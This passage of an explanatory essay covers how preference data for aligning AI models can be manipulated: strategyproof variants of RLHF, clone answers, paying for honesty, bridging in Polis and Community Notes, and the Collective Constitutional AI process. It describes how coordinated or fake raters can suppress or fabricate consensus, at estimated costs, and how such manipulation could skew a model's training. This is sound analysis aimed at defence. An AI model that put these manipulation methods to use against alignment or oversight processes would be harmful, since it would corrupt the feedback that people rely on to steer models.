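Picking the dictator by lottery does not solve the problem, because an answer that is nobody's first choice can never win, even if nearly everybody would be happy with it. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, but all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. The second choice would give them a total of 9.9, but a random dictator always picks a favourite, which gives a total of only about 1.

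If the annotators had all preferred the same answer, random dictatorship would have chosen it every time. The $1/k$ limit is therefore not very informative about a typical project, but it means that a developer who wants both honesty and high welfare has to assume something about people's preferences or what the model can do.

### Taking the median of reward functions

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which makes such assumptions. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of feature weights that makes an annotator's recorded choices most probable.

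The developer first calculates this estimate separately for each annotator. Because the labels are noisy, the developer also calculates a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the annotator is reporting. The developer then takes the median weight for each feature across all annotators. Since each annotator's weights could lie anywhere in their region, there is a range of possible medians. The developer scores each way the model could behave using the possible median that gives it the lowest score, and trains the model to make this worst-case score as high as possible.

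In the earlier example, the liar's claim about bullet points would have no effect. Nine of the ten annotators give that feature a weight of zero, so the median is zero whatever weight the tenth reports.

The guarantee of honesty relies on both the median and the assumption that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable averages form a box, or hyperrectangle. If the weights were known exactly, the best model would set each feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who wants more humour can only help by reporting a positive weight, and its size makes no difference.

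Real annotators reveal their weights only through noisy choices, so a small incentive to lie remains. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that an annotator can gain by lying is

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each annotator labels, and $\kappa$ is larger when those comparisons reveal less about the ways the model might behave. Four times as many labels halve the possible gain. The annotator cannot affect $\kappa$, which depends on the comparisons the developer chose and not on the labels.

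The loss of welfare, again without constants and logarithms, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best possible behaviour. The first term shrinks as more annotators join, but the second grows. If a project expands from 10 annotators to 100, each of them must label 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the whole project needs 1,000 times as many labels. This may be an artefact of a cautious proof, but it makes the guarantee of little use to a developer with thousands of annotators who each label a few dozen comparisons.

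The box assumption is also hard to satisfy. A model may be unable to give instructions for a chemical synthesis that are both complete and harmless, so a vote for completeness is partly a vote against safety. Stanford makes a similar point about voting separately on several issues, which works only if people's preferences on one issue don't depend on what happens with the others. The method also needs a list of features that captures what people care about in an answer, and it assumes their rewards are weighted sums of those features.

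Finally, the welfare guarantee relies on the median being close to the average when there are many annotators. This is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose the feature is jokes about a small community. Eighty annotators like the jokes slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and the other 20, who belong to the community, strongly object, with a weight of −1. The average weight is −0.12, so the jokes do more harm than good, but the median is 0.1, so the model will tell as many of them as it can. Recruiting more annotators in the same proportions would change neither the average nor the median.

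### Influence in proportion to numbers

Kim and colleagues instead accept that groups will try to manipulate the result, and they limit how much each group can gain based on the group's size.

Suppose 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. The reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores, a difference of about 0.04, but reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give the first answer every time. The same happens in Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a newer method that looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote. If just over 1% of annotators change sides, the language model switches completely to the second answer. In practice, developers usually keep the model close to its starting point, which makes the switch less abrupt, but neither method aims to give each answer in proportion to the share of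 annotators who prefer it.

Kim and colleagues therefore propose two axioms, or conditions that a rule should always satisfy. Let $w$ be the share of annotators whose favourite is a given answer, and let $\pi$ be the probability that the trained model gives that answer. The first axiom, *population-proportional alignment*, requires

$$\pi \ge \alpha w,$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the annotators' preferences. If $\alpha$ is 1, every group gets at least its full share. The second axiom, *population-bounded manipulability*, limits what the group can achieve by lying about its ranking. Whatever its members report, the probability of their favourite answer must satisfy

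$$\pi' \le \gamma_1 w+\gamma_2,$$

where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. Only a group that includes everybody can then be certain of getting its way.

Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms perfectly, with $\alpha=1$, $\gamma_1=1$ and $\gamma_2=0$. A group that makes up 5% of annotators determines 5% of the answers, whether or not its members lie about their second and third choices. But RLHF data usually consist of comparisons pooled from many people, which do not show how many annotators rank each answer first.

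To prove this, Kim and colleagues compare two populations. In the first, a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B. In the second, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third rank them C, B, A. In both populations, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C, so the pooled data are identical. But random dictatorship should choose B a third of the time in the first population and never in the second.

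The data do set an upper limit on each group. Annotators whose favourite is A will choose it in every comparison, so they cannot be more numerous than the people who choose A against its toughest rival. Kim and colleagues call this smallest share of support $u$ and give each answer a probability in proportion to it:

$$\pi_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the example, $u$ is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for each of the others, so the model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. These proportions are wrong for both populations, but in each population every group gets at least three quarters of its proper share. When there are only two answers, the method recovers the exact proportions, such as 51% and 49%.

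Because of the missing information, the guarantee against manipulation is much weaker than that of random dictatorship. Kim and colleagues prove that a group's favourite answer can receive at most

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w}\le \tfrac12 w+\tfrac12 .$$

| True size of the group | Random dictatorship | General limit for the pooled method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 45% | 45% | 72.5% |

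A limit of 52.5% is not much protection against a group of 5%, but the first half of the formula is often stricter. If everyone outside the group prefers the same alternative to the group's favourite, then $u$ equals $w$ and the limit falls to 5%. A group can get more than its share only if its favourite has wider support. For example, if the favourite gets at least 30% in every comparison, the group's limit is 24%.

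The method also does well on the earlier example of 100 annotators. With honest reports, the model gives A 44% of the time, B 36% and C 20%. If all 45 supporters of B falsely rank C above A, B rises to 45%, which matches their share of the annotators. They still gain by misreporting, so the method is not strategyproof, but they gain much less than under the Borda count, where the same misreport took B from never winning to always winning.

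Kim and colleagues tested manipulation on a ranking of 20 films, using preferences from 1,297 people. On average, a group that lied raised the probability of its favourite film by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under NLHF. The gain was less than 0.1 points under a version of the new method that leans slightly towards the most popular films.

Overall, annotators preferred the proportional method's choice to a random film about 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. Some loss of popularity is unavoidable, because no rule can both give every group a share and always choose an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative.

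The researchers also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and measured its proportionality, but not its resistance to misreported preferences. On questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group received about 9% of its proper share under the new method, compared with almost nothing under DPO. On two sets of more realistic prompts, the new method's advantage over DPO was small for expertise and larger for style. Another AI model supplied the preferences for those prompts and classified the answers, so these results are weak evidence about human annotators.

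### Copies of the same answer

A rule can resist false rankings and still be vulnerable to a change in the list of options. Suppose 60 annotators prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Someone then adds a slightly worse copy of B. The 60 now rank the answers A, B, copy, and the 40 rank them B, copy, A. The Borda scores are 120 for A, 140 for B and 40 for the copy, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. An and Du list this weakness to "clones" among the flaws that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

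Clones can arise without an attacker, because a language model can easily write the same refusal in ten ways. But anyone who can influence which answers annotators compare could also add clones on purpose, without the extra accounts that a Sybil attack needs.

Some voting rules, including ranked pairs and the rule behind NLHF, resist clones. In the example, A beats both B and its copy by 60 to 40, so NLHF still chooses A. However, a rule that resists clones can still reward misreporting. Kim and colleagues describe a case with three groups of almost equal size, where one group can make NLHF output its favourite answer almost always instead of never by lying about which of the other two answers it prefers.

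The pooled proportional method has the opposite weakness. Suppose 95% of annotators want a model to refuse a dangerous request and 5% want it to comply. If there is one way to refuse and one way to comply, the model complies 5% of the time. Now suppose there are ten ways to comply, and annotators have no consistent preference among them. Each has 5% support against the refusal and 50% against each of the other nine, so each has a $u$ of 0.05. The refusal's $u$ is 0.95, so the total is 1.45 and the model complies about 34% of the time.

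This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the share of each separate answer, not the combined share of answers with the same effect. A developer could prevent the problem by sorting answers into kinds, such as "refuses" and "complies", before applying the formula. Random dictatorship would not need this step, because the 5% would have 5% of the influence no matter how many ways there were to comply.

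### Voting on each choice separately

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that more strategyproof rules are possible when there are many choices between two options and participants care about the total effect of those choices. As in the work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, but Wojtowicz and colleagues do not have to assume that the features can vary independently.

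In this setting, the developer can use "voting by issues". For each choice, the system records which side each person is on, but not how strongly they feel. The developer then applies any rule under which more support never hurts an option and a unanimous preference always prevails, such as a simple majority, a supermajority, or choosing each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote. All of these rules are strategyproof, because a false vote on a choice can only move that choice in the direction the voter dislikes.

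The last version has the same average effect as random dictatorship. It does not need a lottery over people each time the model answers, because a single model can provably reproduce the effect or approximate it as closely as the developer likes. Pooled comparisons can also be enough here, because with only two options a person's vote reveals their favourite. This avoids the problem of missing information that troubled Kim and colleagues.

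More surprisingly, ordinary pooled RLHF also becomes strategyproof under certain conditions. Annotators must always choose the option they prefer, and the model must face the same mix of choices in use as in training. The model must also choose at random according to its scores, instead of always picking the highest-scoring option.

In the example with A, B and C, the supporters of B lied by choosing C over A. This helped them because it lowered A's score in a contest that only one answer could win. If the model instead chooses between two answers at a time, the lie makes it choose C, the answer they like least, over A more often and doesn't help B against A. Much of the incentive to lie in RLHF therefore comes from the last stage of training, when the developer turns small differences in score into a single winner. Commercial chatbots go through that stage and answer questions that annotators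 never saw, so they do not meet the conditions.

Strategyproof rules can still produce poor results. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare when a majority weakly prefers one option and a small group strongly prefers the opposite. They also estimated real people's preferences on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and "trolley problems", which ask whom to save in an accident. The loss was limited in all four cases because such lopsided disagreements did not arise. They did not test whether people would misreport their preferences.

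### Paying for honesty

Economists often encourage honesty by charging people when their report changes the result. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each person pays the amount of value that everyone else loses because of their participation. Suppose Ana's report switches a model from answer B to answer A, and everyone else together values B at \$3 more than A. Ana pays \$3. If A is worth \$5 more than B to her, she still gains \$2. If it is worth only \$2 more, exaggerating to get A would lose her \$1.

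Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several research groups have adapted this idea to RLHF, but consider payments impractical in many real projects. Annotators expect to be paid for their work, not charged for their opinions. The mechanism also weighs preferences by how much participants would pay, so a rich participant's mild preference can outweigh a poor participant's urgent one. It would deter someone from misreporting to get a slightly better result for themselves, but not a hostile contributor willing to pay to cause damage.

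Developers can also use peer prediction, which pays annotators more for reports that match or help to predict other people's. This encourages careful work when honest people tend to agree, but when they do not, simple versions penalise sincere dissenters. A coordinated group can also earn the reward by submitting the same false report.

### Majority or proportional influence

Voting by issues allows both majority and proportional rules, so the need for honest reporting does not determine which a developer should use. The table compares them for choices between two options when the developer knows how many people support each option.

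| Group | Share of outcomes under majority rule | Share under proportional influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% who want dangerous instructions | 0% | 5% |
| 20% who object to jokes about their community | 0% | 20% |
| 49% who prefer an informal tone | 0% | 49% |
| 55% who are hostile | 100% | 55% |

Proportional influence works best for questions such as tone, where it does no harm if the model sometimes follows each group. It also limits the damage if attackers become a majority. But it gives a hostile 5% of contributors 5% of outcomes, which is far too much when the outcome is dangerous. If a model complies with 5% of requests for instructions to make a weapon, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting them, provided each answer is independent. Majority rule avoids this because the hostile 5% would be outvoted every time.

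The community that wants the jokes to stop does badly under both rules, because even a proportional rule would allow 80% of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer more direct protection by having the developer maximise total welfare without letting anyone's welfare fall below a set floor. They tested this with the estimated preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Pooled RLHF and random dictatorship both left some annotators worse off than a model that chose at random. The floors prevented losses greater than the developer allowed, but average welfare fell, mostly because satisfying a few people's wishes made everyone else worse off.

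Those few people could be a mistreated minority or saboteurs. An annotator who sincerely wants harmful answers is worse off when the model is safe, so a floor would give that person extra weight. The floor also gives everyone a reason to exaggerate their losses. A developer would therefore have to decide which losses deserve protection, a judgement for which Harsanyi gave no clear test.

Under a strategyproof rule, a hostile contributor does best by voting for the harm they really want, so the rule for each question determines how much that vote can achieve. A developer could use proportional influence for tone and require 95% support before a model may answer a request classed as dangerous. Under voting by issues, this mixture of rules would still give nobody a reason to lie, as long as the developer fixed the rules before seeing the votes. But the high threshold would let any 6% of contributors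 block an answer. If the developer classed ordinary questions about medicines as dangerous, a hostile group of that size could stop the model from answering them.

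## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Under majority or proportional voting, a faction gains influence by adding members, whether real or fake. Bridging removes much of that advantage because it ranks items by the support they get from people who usually disagree, so a thousand extra votes from one side achieve little unless the other side also approves. Public bodies use bridging in Polis, a consultation platform, and X uses it in Community Notes, where users fact-check one another's posts. Tests of Community Notes suggest that bridging makes some attacks much harder but leaves others surprisingly easy.

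### Multiplying support across groups

Participants in a Polis consultation write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Taiwan used the platform to discuss how to regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software finds groups of like-minded people without asking about their politics. It records the votes in a table, with 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 for a pass, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike appear close together, and divides the map into two to five opinion groups. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

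For each group $g$ and statement $c$, the software estimates the share of members who agree as

$$P(g,c)=\frac{1+A(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)},$$

where $N$ is the number of members who voted on the statement and $A$ is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to a half when nobody has voted. The statement's *group-aware consensus* is the product of these shares over all groups:

$$C(c)=\prod_{g}P(g,c).$$

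Suppose 1,000 people form one group of 900 and another of 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Support in the group of 900 | Support in the group of 100 | Share of all votes | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 0.20 |
| Second | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

The first statement gets more total votes, while the second scores higher on bridging. If 9,000 more people with the same views joined the larger group, the first statement would have about 94% of all votes, but its consensus score would still be 0.20.

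An attacker has far more influence in the smaller group. If 40 fake accounts joined it, supported the first statement and opposed the second, the first would narrowly win. The same 40 accounts in the larger group would change almost nothing. Bridging therefore still needs a defence against false identities, especially where there are few honest participants.

A small group can also block a statement by itself, but only if the software identifies it as a group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the organisation behind Polis, presents this veto as protection against the tyranny of the majority. It also warns that the score can vary a lot depending on how the software draws the groups. If the sharpest disagreement in the consultation had been about another subject, the software might have split the same 1,000 people into two groups of 500, with 50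 members of the minority in each. The first statement would then have had 87.5% support in both groups and won by 0.76 to 0.56.

An organiser can avoid this by fixing the groups in advance. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) used groups based on characteristics such as age, religion and political party, and looked for the responses with the most support in whichever group supported them least. An attacker cannot join such a group by voting like its members, but could lie about belonging to it.

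Ranking ideas only by their lowest support in any group can favour an idea that represents almost nobody. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, imagine 100 Republicans who all agree with each other and 100 Democrats who do the same. If one person from each party agrees on something else, that idea has 1% support in both parties and beats an idea that all the Republicans and none of the Democrats like. An organiser can prevent this by also requiring minimum support, such as 60% in every group.

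### How Community Notes scores a note

When a post on X seems misleading, a contributor can propose a short note that corrects it or adds context. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. X originally published notes by majority rule, but in March 2022 it switched to bridging, which requires agreement between contributors who usually disagree (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Meta and TikTok have since adopted similar systems.

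The software predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n .$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the overall mean, which reflects how readily people on the site rate notes as helpful. The rater intercept, $i_u$, measures how much more generous this rater is than average. The note intercept, $i_n$, measures how helpful people find the note after the model accounts for the other terms, and it serves as the note's score. The viewpoint factors, $f_u$ and $f_n$, place the rater and the note on a single scale that usually corresponds to left and right in politics. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, so the model attributes high ratings from like-minded raters to their shared viewpoint instead of the note's quality.

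X infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings rather than asking for their politics. The software finds the intercepts and viewpoint factors that best fit all past ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the intercepts as on the viewpoint factors, so the model tends to explain a rating by viewpoint where possible. Revel and Pénigaud suspect, but have not proven, that this makes raters look polarised even when their ratings are not, which would mean that the fitting method creates some of the divisions the system bridges.

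The basic rule is to publish a note if $i_n$ is above 0.40 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the raters' viewpoints are already known, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against viewpoint. The slope of the line is $f_n$. Its height at the middle of the viewpoint scale, minus the overall mean and the raters' generosity, is $i_n$.

Suppose that one side's raters are at 0.5 on the scale and the other side's are at −0.5, that the overall mean is 0.17, and that the raters are neither generous nor harsh. A note that 95% of one side and 20% of the other rate as helpful gets an intercept of about 0.41 and a slope of 0.75. A note that 75% of each side rate as helpful gets an intercept of 0.58 and a slope of 0. The penalties would lower these figures slightly. The first note barely reaches the required score, and its slope makes it too one-sided to publish.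 Adding supporters from the same side would hardly move the line, because it already passes through that side's average.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.85 million notes in X's data up to January 2025. Almost 60% of all ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had qualified for public display, and 88.1% had not yet received enough agreement.

X has added several safeguards to this formula. It requires raters to verify a phone number, looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. X also filters out raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the system's final decisions. Like the contributor filters used on training data, this filter can remove a sincere dissenter as easily as a saboteur.

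### Suppressing helpful notes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (November 2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues tested whether a minority of raters could stop the system from publishing good notes. They simulated ratings, so that they knew how helpful each note really was, and ran X's published code on them. Most of their datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed much as they are on X.

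In an easy test where 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With realistic gaps in the ratings, it withheld roughly 40% even when everyone was honest, and more than 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. A developer should therefore not assume that a good proposal failed because somebody sabotaged it.

The researchers then added bad raters who, without coordinating, marked down notes they knew to be helpful. When these raters made up about 12% of all raters and marked down every helpful note, the system published only unhelpful notes. At lower shares, the filter that compares raters with final decisions removed most of them. Above that share, they had enough influence over the decisions to look reliable.

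Coordinated raters marked down only helpful notes that leaned one way, as a political group might do to protect its own side's posts. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every helpful note they targeted, and notes that leaned the other way were unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they chose to rate notes from their own side. The attack was hardest when honest raters were not polarised and chose notes to rate regardless of slant.

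More than 1.1 million people have rated notes on X, so these percentages would require a very large campaign there. A fifth of the raters is about 230,000 people. The simulated attackers could also recognise helpful notes perfectly, which made the attack easier. But they were spread at random across all the notes, while raters on X can choose what to rate. A much smaller group could make up a fifth of the raters on a few chosen notes, though the researchers did not simulate that attack.

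Coordinated suppression cut the share of targeted notes that the system published from about 20% to 1%, and Truong and colleagues suggest watching for such drops to detect it. But X would need to know which notes belong to the targeted group, and the algorithm's estimates of slant can be inaccurate.

Some notes on the real site lose their status after publication. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that this is especially common on posts about high-stakes topics. The cause could be an organised campaign, ordinary partisanship or honest raters who arrived late and disagreed.

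### Fabricating agreement

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which a group gets a poor note published. Bridging should make this difficult because the group needs approval from people on both sides. But the software infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so accounts controlled by one person can appear to be opponents, and their agreement then looks like a consensus.

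The attacker in the study controlled several accounts and could see only public information, which includes X's code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. In simulations on real data, fewer than ten extra ratings were enough to lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold, and up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold. Fewer than ten were not enough to lift any note that the system already classed as unhelpful.

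The researchers also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. Voting by issues is strategyproof only if more support never hurts an option, and Community Notes does not meet that condition.

The researchers estimated the cost of moving one note by assuming ten ratings from ten accounts. Each account needs a prepaid phone plan at about \$3 a month, and each rating takes about five cents' worth of time, so the total is about \$30.50, almost all of it for the accounts. Stricter identity checks would raise the cost but would also keep out some legitimate contributors.

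X instead introduced a filter that asks randomly sampled contributors to rate particular notes and recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the original, X does not display the note. Contributors can still rate any note, but attackers can no longer count on their own ratings being in the sample. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about \$3,000.

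A government or a large company could still afford that, and the estimate comes from a cost model, not an attack on the live site. The \$30.50 is probably too low for X as a whole, because the study examined only the core formula, without most of the safeguards. Published notes also attract new ratings, which may get a bad note removed. However, a more sophisticated attacker might need fewer ratings than the researchers' method. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, which gave them the access to fix the weakness but also an interest in how serious it appears.

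### What bridging leaves out

Bridging can fail without fake accounts if one side refuses to accept a fact. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a new batch. One post had 4.6 million views. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) traces the claim to a screenshot of an automated news feed that had updated some candidates a minute before others. Pratt had received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. Contributors wrote over 50 notes explaining this, and many people rated them, but none of the notes reached the required agreement.

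NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked at 189 X posts with false claims about the 2026 midterm elections and found Community Notes on only 13, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The count does not separate posts where raters disagreed about a note from posts where nobody had written a good one. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines the ratings themselves and finds that notes about scams easily win support from both sides, while notes about elections and Gaza do so much less often. Requiring agreement therefore works least well on the subjects that organised groups have the most reason to manipulate.

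Requiring agreement across groups also does little for a minority that wants something to change. Suppose 95% of a community and 10% of a larger group agree that a chatbot should stop telling jokes about the community. The request has a group-aware consensus of about 0.10. A statement that the jokes are fine, with 5% support in the community and 90% in the larger group, gets about 0.05. Neither is close to broad agreement, so the developer has no reason to change what the chatbot already does. The community can block a new rule but cannot obtain one, so its veto does not help if the chatbot already tells the jokes. A hostile group gets the same veto if the software recognises it as a separate group.

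Another criticism is that seeking agreement produces rules too vague to use. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI funded to involve the public in decisions about AI, most of which collected statements and looked for consensus. Moats and Ganguly observe that American Republicans and Democrats might both accept that the wisdom of elders is important, but that this would hardly help a chatbot decide what to say. They prefer the approach of a project called Recursive Public, which mapped the range of opinions as a starting point for negotiation.

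Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, goes further and argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus". In her view, people form opinions through their relations with others, and votes on isolated statements hide the conflicts between them. She quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one trial because its members saw no connection between the statements the software presented as their consensus. This is one group's experience, and Connor otherwise relies mainly on media coverage and the developers' public remarks. But it does show that several statements can score highly without forming an agreed policy. People may support each of two rules without having considered what to do when the rules conflict.

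### From fact-checking to rules for AI

Konya and colleagues provide more direct evidence about AI. In one of the ten OpenAI projects, they used bridging to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each set of guidelines involved at least 1,500 Americans, took about two weeks and cost around \$10,000. Participants discussed the subject in writing and voted on each other's responses. GPT-4 turned the responses with the broadest support into draft rules, which experts and then a second group of participants helped to revise.

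In the final votes, between 75% and 81% of participants supported each set of guidelines, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers measured. The vaccine guidelines had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some of the rules were also quite specific. One told the assistant to trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two disagree, which answers part of the objection about vagueness. (Collective Constitutional AI also relied on bridging, using Polis's formula to choose principles for a model.)

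These results support using bridging for shared defaults, such as whether an assistant should remind people that it is not a doctor. People can accept such a rule without thinking it ideal, and if they disagree, the developer can often let users choose. Rights are different because they protect people whose neighbours may not want to protect them. If a community were protected from demeaning answers only when every other group approved, a group that wanted to demean it could block the protection.

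Konya and colleagues partly separated the two by asking GPT-4 to compare each rule with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It found no conflicts. This check might catch a rule that violates someone's rights, but it would not detect the absence of a rule that a minority needs. The researchers also acknowledge that their process does not handle questions where no consensus exists and somebody must still decide. They suggest that another measure, such as a simple approval vote, could replace bridging in those cases.

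Their participants came from a paid panel that matched the US census, and the trials measured support, not resistance to sabotage. A developer who wants evidence on attacks still has to look to Community Notes, which concerns fact-checking. The 12%, the 20% and the \$30.50 all depend on how people rate notes on X, so they cannot be used to predict what an attack on a consultation about AI would require. Disagreement also has different consequences for a chatbot. X shows no note if raters cannot agree on one, but a chatbot must respond to a question somehow, even if only by refusing, so a failure to agree leaves the developer's existing choice in place.

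The weakness that Selvam and colleagues found also affects any system that infers people's viewpoints from their votes, including Polis. Polis shows statements in a partly random order, but participants can vote on as many as they like, so a patient attacker will eventually reach the ones they want to influence. A developer could copy X's remedy by asking a random sample of verified people to vote on the leading proposals, then investigating any proposal that gets much less support from them than in the open vote.

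Such a sample would need extra members of small communities. If a community makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will include about 20 of its members. Even if all of them answered honestly, their measured support for a rule could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

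## Taking in written contributions from the public

Members of the public who write proposals for a vote may raise problems that a developer never considered, but they may also submit abuse, spam or text meant to manipulate the software that reads it. Organisers therefore remove some submissions, combine others and turn the rest into rules that a model can follow. Attackers can target any of these steps, and organisers can lose legitimate views at each one.

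### From 1,127 statements to 275

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to write principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The company did not track race, so the researchers could not balance the sample for it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this step had produced poor data. The screening probably prevented some careless answers, but it also excluded people who have not followed AI but are affected by it, such as a job applicant whose CV a model has rejected.

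Participants used a version of Polis. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", because people in earlier pilots had not known what to write. Participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which reduced repetition and nonsense. This rule would also slow an attacker posting statements from many accounts.

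The researchers set their moderation criteria in advance. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, offensive, irrelevant, or too badly worded to understand. Where possible, they rewrote a statement instead of removing it. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 of them, about one in four, remained after moderation.

The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the Polis score that multiplies support across opinion groups. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% support in each to qualify.

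A lone saboteur could hardly have got a harmful principle past that threshold, but a few people could have blocked a popular one. If the 38,252 votes were spread evenly across the 275 statements, each statement received about 140, including about 50 from the smaller group. A statement with 90% support in both groups would score about 0.79. Five extra votes against it in the smaller group would lower the score to about 0.72, just below the threshold. The saboteurs would have to find the statement and vote in a way that placed them in that group, which they could do with patience. Recruiting participants through a survey company was therefore an important defence, because an attacker could not simply open five accounts.

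### What moderators can leave out

The researchers set the criteria beforehand, which made it harder to invent a reason for removing an inconvenient statement. They acknowledge that interpreting the criteria still took judgement.

For example, the moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because new principles would not give the model any means of reporting a crime. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot in 2023, but an assistant that can send email could report its user to the police, and many people would have a view on whether it should. They could have kept the statement, marked it as currently impossible, and found out what participants thought.

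Other criteria could remove a minority's request by accident. Suppose someone writes that the model should stop telling jokes about their community. A moderator might reject this as a duplicate of the seed statement "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and the specific complaint would be lost. If the person quotes the jokes to explain the problem, a moderator in a hurry might remove the statement as offensive.

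Rewriting can also change what a statement means. The researchers changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users". The original could also have barred the AI from helping a user write harassing messages to a colleague, but the new version protects only users.

Seven of the 21 seed statements came directly from Anthropic's existing principles. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because there were eventually 275 statements and mainly the first voters would have seen the seeds. However, those voters then wrote statements that later participants used as examples, and counting the statements would not reveal this indirect influence.

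### From public principles to a trained model

The researchers reworded the chosen statements as instructions for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model applies such instructions to pairs of answers, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness. The process is therefore designed to turn text written by the public into instructions to a model, and moderation and voting determine which texts are used.

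The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer.

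These differences are consistent with the two constitutions, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether a model obeyed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so participants had no say in those trade-offs. They did not test how a hostile principle in its constitution would change either model.

### Public advice and company decisions

OpenAI also collects public views, but its staff decide what to do with them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries judged chatbot answers on sensitive subjects. The company wanted to compare their opinions with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

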